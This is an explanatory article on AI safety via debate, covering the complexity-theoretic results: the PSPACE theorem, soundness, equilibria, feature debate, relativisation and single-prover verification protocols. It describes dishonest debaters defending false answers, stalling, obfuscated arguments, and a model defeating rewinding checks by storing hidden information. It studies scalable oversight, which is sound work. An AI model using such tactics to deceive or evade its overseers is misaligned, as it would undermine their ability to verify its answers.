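# Complexity-theoretic guarantees for AI safety via debate, and whether language-model experiments can test them

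## What is AI safety via debate, and what would a guarantee for it say?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find, or even check, without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and analysed it with ideas from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or interaction they require. Theorists have since proved several results about debate. In formal work, a debater is called a "prover" and the judge a "verifier". The debaters are usually named Alice, who makes a claim, and Bob, who disputes or assesses it.

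### The supervision problem

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems partly through human feedback, which works only as far as people can tell good behaviour from bad. For some tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can demonstrate what to do and the system learns by imitation. Other tasks are hard to do but easy to judge. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks that are also hard to judge, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that criticism either, and the criticism may have flaws of its own.

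An extreme case came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. Some came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so people could rely on those without understanding them. Most work has no such checker. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves dozens of defensible choices and some unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to grade the result directly.

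### The game

Debate grew out of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly. Irving described it to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* as a variant of that scheme, in which successive arguments do the breaking down. The 2018 version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
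3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge needs an instruction for step 4, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Both debaters are free to defend the truth, whereas a debating club would assign one of them to the false side. The hope is that the rewards push both to defend the truth.

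The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for the board game Go, which also illustrates why a weak judge might be enough. A novice cannot tell whether a single move by a champion program is good, but if two copies of the program play the game to the end, the novice only has to count the score to see which one won.

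The 2018 design uses debate mainly for training. After training, users can take the answer from step 2 and skip the rest. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes to keep running the debate after deployment, without a human judge, and to trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no flaw.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. One reason to believe it is that a liar has to defend a whole story, while an honest opponent has to refute only one part. But people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a judge who starts with a false belief may reject a sound refutation, making the liar's job easier than the honest debater's.

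### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

The paper's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, but Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge favours Alaska again. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

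Suppose that in the two-statement version there are fifty possible destinations, and the judge can say which of any two is better. Working alone, the judge needs at least 49 comparisons to find the best one. In the debate, the judge makes only one comparison, between Alice's choice and Bob's, because Bob does the searching. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best destination at the start.

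Longer debates save the judge far more work. If there are ten sensible options for each statement, a debate of six statements can go a million different ways. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which no judge could read. The judge sees only one path of six statements. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater chose the strongest statement it could find at each turn, so the alternatives would have served it no better. For the same reason, a debater may not switch to a new answer. If Alice first answered "Alaska" and then said "no, Hawaii" in the second statement, Alice should lose, because Bali had been enough to defeat Alaska.

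This reasoning assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater uses the best available strategy, however much computation it needs. If Bob had not known about expedited passports, Alice would have won with a bad argument, and the judge could not have told from the transcript that it was bad.

### Finding, checking and asking

Complexity theory has precise terms for the difference between producing an answer and judging one. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that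 a polynomial-time algorithm M can check. In symbols, the answer to x is "yes" exactly when some short w exists with M(x, w) = 1.

Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use the familiar example of a Sudoku puzzle, which is slow to solve but takes seconds to check once completed. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

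Whether P and NP differ was an open question in early December 2026, though most computer scientists believe they do. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%, up from 95% before AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in November.

Irving and colleagues map complexity classes onto ways of training. Training a system on a supervisor's own answers corresponds to P, and training it to search for answers that the supervisor then checks corresponds to NP. Debate adds an opponent, and under optimal play the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

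Nobody can write human judgement down as an algorithm, so theorists model it as an oracle that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. Anyone in the game may query the oracle, but nobody may inspect how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that when a debater queries it, in practice the model is predicting from its training what a person would say, whereas when the judge queries it, a real person has to answer. The number of judge queries is therefore the amount of human labour a debate requires, and much of the theory is about keeping that number small.

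With an oracle, NP becomes the class of problems whose solutions people could verify through a long but not astronomical series of judgements. Finding a business plan, along with a detailed argument that it will work, is plausibly one of these problems. An answer counts as correct if it follows from the oracle's replies, so even a perfect protocol will reproduce any prejudice shared by the people whose judgements the oracle represents.

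### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol consists of the rules, a procedure for the judge, and a prescribed honest strategy for each debater. Suppose that Alice argues for "yes". In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the protocol solves a problem if it meets two conditions, with numbers c and s such that 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0:

- Completeness: if the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
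- Soundness: if the true answer is "no", Alice wins against an honest Bob with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing time in both cases. If an honest debater with limited time still wins, this proves the central claim of 2018, that telling the truth is easier than lying, for that game.

The gap between c and s need not be wide, because the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If a false claim survives one debate a third of the time, the majority verdict of 11 independent debates is wrong about 12% of the time, and that of 101 debates is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

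Both conditions assume that one debater is honest, so neither covers a debate in which Alice lies and Bob, who could expose the lie, keeps quiet. Bob's own interest should rule this out, because he would give up a win by staying silent. Reasoning about the debaters' interests requires game theory.

### Which equilibrium, and on which questions

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Some protocols offer something stronger, a dominant strategy, which is best for a debater no matter what the opponent does.

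Other results use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a follower who sees the leader's move can always win, but no single move beats all three. Likewise, "for every strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's wins" is a weaker statement than "one strategy of Bob's wins against every strategy of Alice's".

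In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) prove soundness in the weaker form, with Alice as leader, by constructing Bob's strategy from Alice's. Li and colleagues obtain the stronger form with a later protocol. They also say that training is much more stable when it aims at a dominant strategy. Their theorems don't establish this, but it is a reasonable judgement about practice, because a best reply has to change whenever the leader's strategy changes, while a dominant strategy stays the same.

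Guarantees also differ in the questions they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for each question separately, while an average-case guarantee holds for a question drawn at random from a stated distribution. If Alice is right on 99% of 10,000 questions, 100 answers are wrong, and they could all concern the topic where errors are most dangerous. Repeating the protocol may not correct them. Under a worst-case guarantee, the chance of error comes from the protocol's own coin tosses, so repeating it with new tosses reduces that chance, but an average-case guarantee allows the same 100 questions to fail every time. An average-case guarantee also stops applying if people start asking questions from a different distribution.

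### A winning strategy exists, but does training find it?

Completeness and soundness are statements about which strategies exist, and they don't show that training will find them. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone how to play it. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play could find an approximate equilibrium and stay there, but they also described how it might not. Debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, states that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

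Later theorems narrow the gap but don't close it. One improvement is to require that the honest strategy take little compute to run, although it may still be hard for a training process to discover. Another is to prove a result about all equilibria. In the corrected July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium of the game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. A developer then doesn't need to worry about which equilibrium training reaches, but must still assume that it reaches one.

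The theorems are about the rules of a game, a class of questions, an oracle, and a set of strategies open to each debater, not about any actual AI system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the strategy sets could stand for all language models of a given architecture and size, and that the judge's procedure could stand for a set of prompts and supporting software. To apply a theorem to a particular model, someone would have to show that the model, its training and its human judges satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what such an argument would need, and they present several of its assumptions as research still to do.

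## What does the PSPACE theorem prove?

Irving and colleagues prove that debate under optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE. For the proof, they replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins, and they put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The number of statements the debaters make then determines which problems the judge can decide.

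### From no debate to a long one

With no debate, H has to answer the question q alone, so it can decide only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement x, the answer is "yes" whenever some x makes H(q, x) = 1, which is the definition of NP.

A second statement lets Bob reply. Suppose an engineer has a circuit of 1,000 logic gates and asks whether some circuit of 900 gates would do the same job. Alice can propose a smaller circuit, x, but the judge can't easily check it. If the circuit has 100 input wires, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and the two circuits might disagree on only one of them. Bob has to name that input, y, and the judge runs both circuits on y to see whether the outputs match. Alice wins against a perfect opponent only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Problems of this form, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, make up the class Σ₂P. The holiday debate has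 the same form, since Alice needs a destination that beats every destination Bob could name.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". A mate-in-two chess problem has three, because White must have a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a move that gives mate. Debates with a fixed number of statements, n, decide the problems in ΣₙP, and these classes together form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate decides all of PSPACE.

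| Statements | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number, n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the length of q | the same, with a growing number of turns | PSPACE |

Letting the number of statements grow with the question matters because, if P equals NP, a debate of fixed length adds nothing to what the judge can decide alone. The judge could compute the best last statement in polynomial time, then the best one before it, and so on, so every fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P. That argument fails when the number of statements grows, because each step could, for example, square the running time, and the total may then no longer be polynomial.

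### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper is that every problem in PSPACE has a debate, with a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of statements, in which optimal play gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues prove it in two lines by citing a textbook result about quantified Boolean formulas, which are logical formulas whose variables are each either 0 or 1 and are each introduced by "there is" or "for all".

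Here is a small example of such a formula: there is an x such that for all y there is a z with (x = 1 or y = 1) and z ≠ y. In the debate version, Alice chooses the "there is" variables and Bob chooses the "for all" variables, in the order they appear. Alice sets x = 1, Bob sets y to either value, and Alice sets z to the opposite of y. The judge puts the three values into the formula and finds it true. The order of the turns matters because if Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could win by copying her value, so the reordered formula is false.

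The textbook result is that a polynomial-time procedure can turn any PSPACE question into a formula of this kind that is true exactly when the answer is "yes". To see why, suppose a computer answers the question using S bits of memory, counting everything in it that can change, and stays in the "yes" state once it gets there. The computer has at most 2^S possible states, so if it runs for longer than 2^S steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The question is then whether it gets from its starting state, A, to the "yes" state, B, in 2^S steps.

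Alice claims that it does. She names the state M that the computer is in halfway through. Bob picks one half, either A to M or M to B, and Alice has to defend that half by naming its midpoint. After S rounds only one step of the computation is left, and the judge checks it by running the computer for one step. If Alice's claim is true, she names the real midpoint each time, so both halves are true and she can defend whichever one Bob picks. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever state she names. Bob picks a false half each time, and the judge ends up checking a step that the computer would not take.

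Alice's statements are S bits long and Bob's are one bit, so the whole debate takes S × (S + 1) bits. For a computer with 1,000 bits of memory, that is about a million bits, even though the computation might run for 10³⁰¹ steps. The debate stays short because Bob picks one half for Alice to prove at each level. If she had to prove both, the proof would double in size each time.

The mathematics behind AI debate dates from *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At an existential branch it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can decide in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary machine can decide with polynomial memory. In their proof, the machine guesses the midpoint of a computation and then checks both halves,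 a technique adapted from Walter Savitch. They also showed that limiting the number of switches between the two kinds of branch gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues added the idea of having one AI system make the existential choices, another make the universal ones, and a person do the final check.

Debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE either. A machine with polynomial memory can determine who wins by checking the possible transcripts one at a time. There may be exponentially many, but it only has to store the current one and the results so far along that path.

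### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes up to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of binary digits. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check.

For n = 5, there are 11 primes up to 32: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. Suppose Alice claims there are 12. In each round, she says how many primes are in each half of the current range, and the judge checks that the two numbers add up to the total she has already claimed for that range. Bob then picks the half to continue with.

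| Round | Range | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 5 | 17–32 |
| 2 | 17–32 | 6 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 25–32 |
| 3 | 25–32 | 3 | 0 + 3 | 0 + 2 | 29–32 |
| 4 | 29–32 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 31–32 |
| 5 | 31–32 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 32 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 32 is prime. The judge sees that it is even, and Bob wins.

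Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but because her total is one too high, the errors in her two halves must add up to one, so at least one half must be wrong. The same holds in every later round, as long as Bob keeps picking a wrong half, until a single number is left. If she says 11 at the start and tells the truth throughout, her final claim will be correct whichever number Bob leads her to. But the outcome also depends on Bob. If he had picked 1–16 in the first round, where Alice's count of 6 is correct, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total.

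The gap between the judge's work and the debaters' is much wider in a larger case. The records page of primecount, a prime-counting program, lists a 2020 result of 78,908,656,317,357,166,866,404,346 primes up to 2⁹². Record computations like this often take weeks or months. In a debate about that number, Bob would make 92 choices. The judge would do 92 additions on numbers of about 26 digits and then test whether one number of at most 28 digits is prime, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

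The gap widens as n grows. As *Computing the Prime Counting Function* explains, a test from 2002 decides whether a number is prime in time polynomial in its number of digits, while all known ways of counting primes take exponential time. The fastest need about √x steps to count the primes up to x, according to *A Note on Algorithms for Computing pₙ* (2025). Going from 100 binary digits to 200 therefore doubles the number of rounds but raises the number of steps for one count from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. Both debaters must compute correct counts, Alice to defend a true total and Bob to know which half of a false one to attack.

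The same halving works for a simulation. Alice states the result after a million steps and after half a million, Bob picks a half, and after twenty choices the judge checks a single step. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. The theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, as part of the question. However, they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic.

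### What the theorem assumes

The theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime-counting debate, both of them can do 10³⁰ steps of work if needed. With limited computing power, Bob might be unable to tell which half is false and would have to guess. The same limit makes room for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

The theorem also assumes optimal play, and in a long debate even rare mistakes can change the outcome. Suppose Bob picks the false half 99% of the time, independently in each round. Over 92 rounds he has only a 40% chance of making no mistakes, and one mistake is enough for Alice to win. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters will sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

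The judge must make no errors. Even a low average error rate doesn't ensure that the right answer wins, because the debaters choose which number the judge has to check. Suppose the debate is about how many primes there are up to 128, and the judge is right about every number except 91, which he believes is prime although it is 7 × 13. The correct answer is 31, but Alice can claim 32 and, each time the range is split, include the extra prime in the part that contains 91. Her other counts are all correct, so she wins whichever parts Bob chooses. If she honestly says 31, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and beat her. The winning answer is the number of integers in the range that the judge believes are prime.

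Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for human bias, including a majority vote of several human judges. A vote would help when people make mistakes independently, but not when most of them make the same mistake, as many might by thinking that 91 is prime.

The fourth assumption, easy to miss in the theorem's wording, is that we can "choose a polynomial time judge" to suit the problem. For counting primes, we choose a judge that can add and test for primality, and for the circuit question, one that can run circuits. One judge could serve for everything in PSPACE if it could evaluate Boolean formulas, but then someone trustworthy would have to translate each question into a formula. Nobody knows how to do this for a question such as whether a company merger would be good for consumers. In a real debate, the judge is a person whose abilities are already fixed. Irving and colleagues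 read the theorem as evidence that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. The theorem does show that good enough judges exist for each problem in PSPACE, but it doesn't show whether people are good enough judges for the questions they care about.

The 2018 paper itself describes the complexity arguments as "analogies only" and says that practical machine learning is unlikely to solve everything in PSPACE. Its more modest conclusion is that, in principle, what debate can achieve is limited by the models and our ability to train them, not by the feedback a weak judge can give.

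### A model in which truth can lose

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a much simpler game, which they call feature debate. They proved that the true answer wins if the debate is long enough, and they constructed questions on which a false answer can win a shorter debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters see all the features, and each names an answer. In each of N rounds, each debater chooses one feature to reveal and can't lie about its value. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on the revealed values, but ignores that the debaters chose the features strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

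If the answer depends on at most N features, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, the judge's error can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Suppose N is ten, so the debate has ten rounds, and the answer is 1 if eleven features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature independently has a 1% chance of being 1, and in fact all eleven are. The honest debater reveals ten of them, while the opponent uses its ten turns on irrelevant features. The judge then gives the true answer a probability of 1%, and this probability approaches zero as the features become rarer.

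Debate fails differently when the question is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the judge learns nothing about the answer until the last feature is known, so both debaters do best to answer "one half", which is always wrong. If 1s are rare, the judge is confident after each one that no more are coming, so every new 1 flips the judge from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other. Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which a dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, the honest debater spends a turn on the solution, and the dishonest one raises another problem, until the rounds run out.

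Kovařík and Carey found that some kinds of debate bring the judge much closer to the truth. In one kind, each feature is an independent piece of evidence, so the odds multiply. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, three facts favour "yes" by factors of 8, 4 and 2, and two facts favour "no" by factors of 4 and 2. After two rounds of optimal play, the judge has heard everything except the weakest fact for "yes", and the odds are 32 to 8, or 80%. All the evidence together would give 89%. In another kind, each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Even if each statement conveys only one bit of a feature, Kovařík and Carey's bound puts the error after 100 rounds below 0.1% of the scale of the question.

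None of this contradicts Theorem 1, because debaters in a feature debate can only present facts, while Alice in the prime-counting debate makes claims about whole ranges of numbers and is bound by them. If we allow such claims, the hard examples become easy. Alice says that all eleven features are 1, and Bob must name one that isn't. For the odd-or-even question with 1,024 features, Alice states the answer for each half and Bob picks a half to split again. After ten choices, one feature is left for the judge to check. A feature debate needs 1,024 rounds to guarantee the truth. Stalling also stops working if a debater loses by switching to a new line of argument, since Bob then has to choose a single problem and stick to it.

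Kovařík and Carey anticipated this reply. They describe high-level claims and commitments as seemingly critical to the success of debate, and list them among the most promising extensions of their model. A small experiment in the 2018 paper supports their view. Two search programs with access to a handwritten digit took turns revealing six of its pixels in total to an image classifier, which received only those pixels. The program arguing for the correct digit won 74.4% of the games when its opponent could choose a false answer during the game, and 88.9% when the opponent had to name one at the start.

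But this reply works only if the judge knows how the parts combine. In the primes example, the judge only has to add. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that for other ways of combining evidence, it isn't clear that challenging one piece of a summary leads to the right verdict. When people argue mainly by listing considerations, and nobody can say exactly how to weigh them together, feature debate may be the closer model.

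Kovařík and Carey propose that developers, who may not know the right answer, rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed and treat a large change in the result as a warning sign. This would catch the judge whose opinion flips with every new fact, but it would miss the eleven rare features and the fair coins, where the judge reaches the same wrong result in either order.

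## Why does the proof need two competing debaters?

One prover is enough for problems with a precise mathematical definition, but the proof needs Bob as well as Alice when the answer depends on human judgement. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that Alice alone can convince a polynomial-time judge of the true answer to any PSPACE problem, and has almost no chance of convincing him of a false one. This result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP, for "interactive proof", is the class of problems that one prover can settle in this way. Debate under optimal play reaches the same class, so adding Bob does not enlarge it.

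### Random numbers in place of Bob

In the prime-counting debate, Bob picked the half in which Alice's count was wrong. If the judge tossed a coin instead, and only one half was wrong in each round, he would have to guess right 92 times in a row to catch the error, a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁷. Shamir's proof, which builds on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, makes random choices effective by ensuring that any lie leads to errors in nearly all the options.

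It does this by turning logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. These expressions match the logic when a and b are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers.

The formula "x or y" is true for three of the four possible settings of x and y. Suppose Alice claims it is true for all four. She and the judge calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The numbers from 0 to 100 then form a finite field, a number system in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work.

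1. The judge asks Alice for the total as a function of x, with the cases y = 0 and y = 1 added together. The true function is x + 1, which is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. Those values add up to 3, so Alice can't use it. She sends the constant 2 instead, because 2 + 2 = 4.
2. The judge picks a random x, say 37. The true function gives 38 there, and Alice's gives 2. The two agree only at x = 1, so she had one chance in 101 of getting away with the lie.
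3. Alice must now defend the claim that, with x = 37, the values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 2. The true function is 37 − 36y, whose values add up to 38, so she has to lie again. She sends the constant 1.
4. The judge picks a random y, say 58, and works out x + y − xy himself. He gets 70, while Alice's function gives 1, and she loses.

If the judge could pick only x = 0 or x = 1, Alice would avoid detection half the time in step 2. Choosing from a larger range helps because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. For a formula with 100 variables that each appear at most 20 times, Alice's chance of avoiding detection in every round is at most 2,000 divided by the size of the field, and the judge can use a field with 10²⁰ elements.

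This version counts solutions. For PSPACE, the formula also contains "for all" and "there is". The judge multiplies the two values when the variable is a "for all" variable and combines them with the rule for "or" when it is a "there is" variable. Extra steps keep the degree of the polynomials low.

### What happens when the formula consults a person

Step 4 requires the judge to evaluate the formula at x = 37 and y = 58. Suppose x and y represent whether a contract includes each of two optional clauses, and the oracle is a lawyer who says whether she would accept the contract. The judge can ask her about all four versions, but can't ask about x = 37 because no version of the contract corresponds to that value.

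The judge could try to calculate the missing value from Alice's real answers. If she accepts every version with at least one of the clauses, the polynomial is the one above, and its value at (37, 58) is 70. If she rejects the version with both clauses, the polynomial becomes x + y − 2xy, and the value is 45. Changing one answer changes the result, so the judge needs all four answers to calculate even one value. For questions 100 bits long, about a dozen characters, he would need around 10³⁰ answers. Alice could tell him the value, but he couldn't check it.

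A proof relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, and no other proof of it could, because the equality can fail once an oracle is added. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that if coin tosses fix the oracle's answers, IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1. IP then doesn't even contain all of co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof.

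An example shows why a single prover is not enough. Call a 100-bit string special if a random oracle answers yes to 100 separate questions about it. Each string has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being special, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so the chance that at least one is special is about 63%. Suppose Alice, the only prover, claims that there are none. If there is one, she can give the replies that an honest prover would give if that string were ordinary. The judge will notice only if he happens to ask the oracle about that string, and even with a million attempts his chance is about 1 in 10²⁴. A competing debater, Bob, can name the string, and the judge can then confirm that it is special with 100 questions.

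The midpoint proof from the 2018 debate theorem still works for the same reason. If the computation consults a person at the single step left for the judge to check, the judge asks the person that question. It is always a real question, and the rest of the proof never depends on what happens inside a step.

A second prover on Alice's side would not help, because the result of Chang and colleagues extends to several cooperating provers, even though such provers can prove everything in the much larger class NEXP when there is no oracle. Competition alone isn't enough either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 1997 paper in which Feige and Kilian used two competing provers to settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds, but its algebraic methods don't relativise.

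### Must a useful result relativise?

In 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute drew from this the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi quote the rule and accept the aim, but argue that debate isn't the only way to achieve it.

Irving limits the rule in several ways. He does not define exactly what it means for a result to fail to relativise, and he would welcome an exception, because methods that fail to relativise are often stronger. The rule applies to judges who resemble people, and other techniques may work where a stronger verifier is available. The rule is also only a necessary condition. An oracle shared by the debaters and the judge represents human intuition and its limits, but a trained model also has intuitions of its own, which it may be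 unable to explain or check. A theorem with one shared oracle omits these, so Brown-Cohen and Irving have proposed representing them with a second oracle.

Human judgement also differs from a random oracle because people tend to give similar answers to similar questions, while a random oracle's answer to one question reveals nothing about its answer to another. Human judgement could therefore be an exception to a result that holds for "almost all oracles", if it has the right kind of structure.

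The barrier also disappears if a known algorithm replaces the person. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, so that it could judge most debates and save human time. Such a model is a circuit, and the judge can look up every gate in it, so in principle a single prover could prove what the model would output, though not that a person would agree.

### Verification without an opponent

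Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. The zero-sum reward is meant to produce truthfulness, but the debate theorems don't show that training will do so. Soundness for a single prover covers every strategy the prover could follow, so only the judge has to be truthful. A prover that refuses to cooperate can withhold a proof, but it has at most a small probability of getting a false answer accepted.

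Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have shown that no such proof system can work for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on all of a million unpredictable answers being right, the judge has to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation or the oracle.

Their main restriction is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same, on every input, whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. (After each change, the computation recalculates any later questions that depend on it.) One of their protocols, Theorem 4.10, works as follows:

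1. Alice runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which stops her from changing it later.
3. She proves, with a standard cryptographic protocol, that the computation outputs "yes" if the answers on the list are correct.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle himself.

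If the true output is "no", robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the list is wrong. If ε is 5% and the judge asks 40 questions, the chance that he misses every error is at most 13%. With 120 questions, this bound falls to 0.2%. The bounds are the same whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million.

Theorems 4.1 and 4.5 don't require cryptography and hold even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The first covers computations whose questions don't depend on earlier answers, and the second allows such dependence in d successive levels. However, if ε is fixed, the judge's computing time grows with the length of the list, though the number of questions he asks does not.

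Cryptography is risky to rely on when the prover is a strong AI system, because the system might break it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. If the results hold, they lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Chen and colleagues use different assumptions, about hash functions and lattice problems, but these carry the same risk.

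Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is software. The judge saves the model's state just after the model has fixed its list, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. Restoring the state erases the first request, so the model can't adapt its later answers to it. (Cross-examination brings a similar idea into debate.) Their Theorem 5.8 gives soundness against a prover with unlimited computing power, and the honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the original computation. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

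| Protocol | Which computations it covers | Oracle questions the judge asks | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint debate | all of PSPACE, with any oracle | at most 1 | an honest opponent who can find the error |
| Chen and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | ε-robust, questions fixed in advance | about 1/ε | robustness |
| Chen and colleagues, Theorem 4.5 | ε-robust, with d levels of questions | about d/ε | robustness |
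| Chen and colleagues, Theorem 4.10 | ε-robust | about 1/ε | robustness and secure hash functions |
| Chen and colleagues, Theorem 5.4 | polynomial size, with a low-degree oracle | 1 | an oracle that answers at field elements, and a hard lattice problem |
| Guan and colleagues, Theorem 5.8 | ε-robust on the input in question | about 1/ε | robustness and control of the model's memory |

### Does human judgement fit the conditions?

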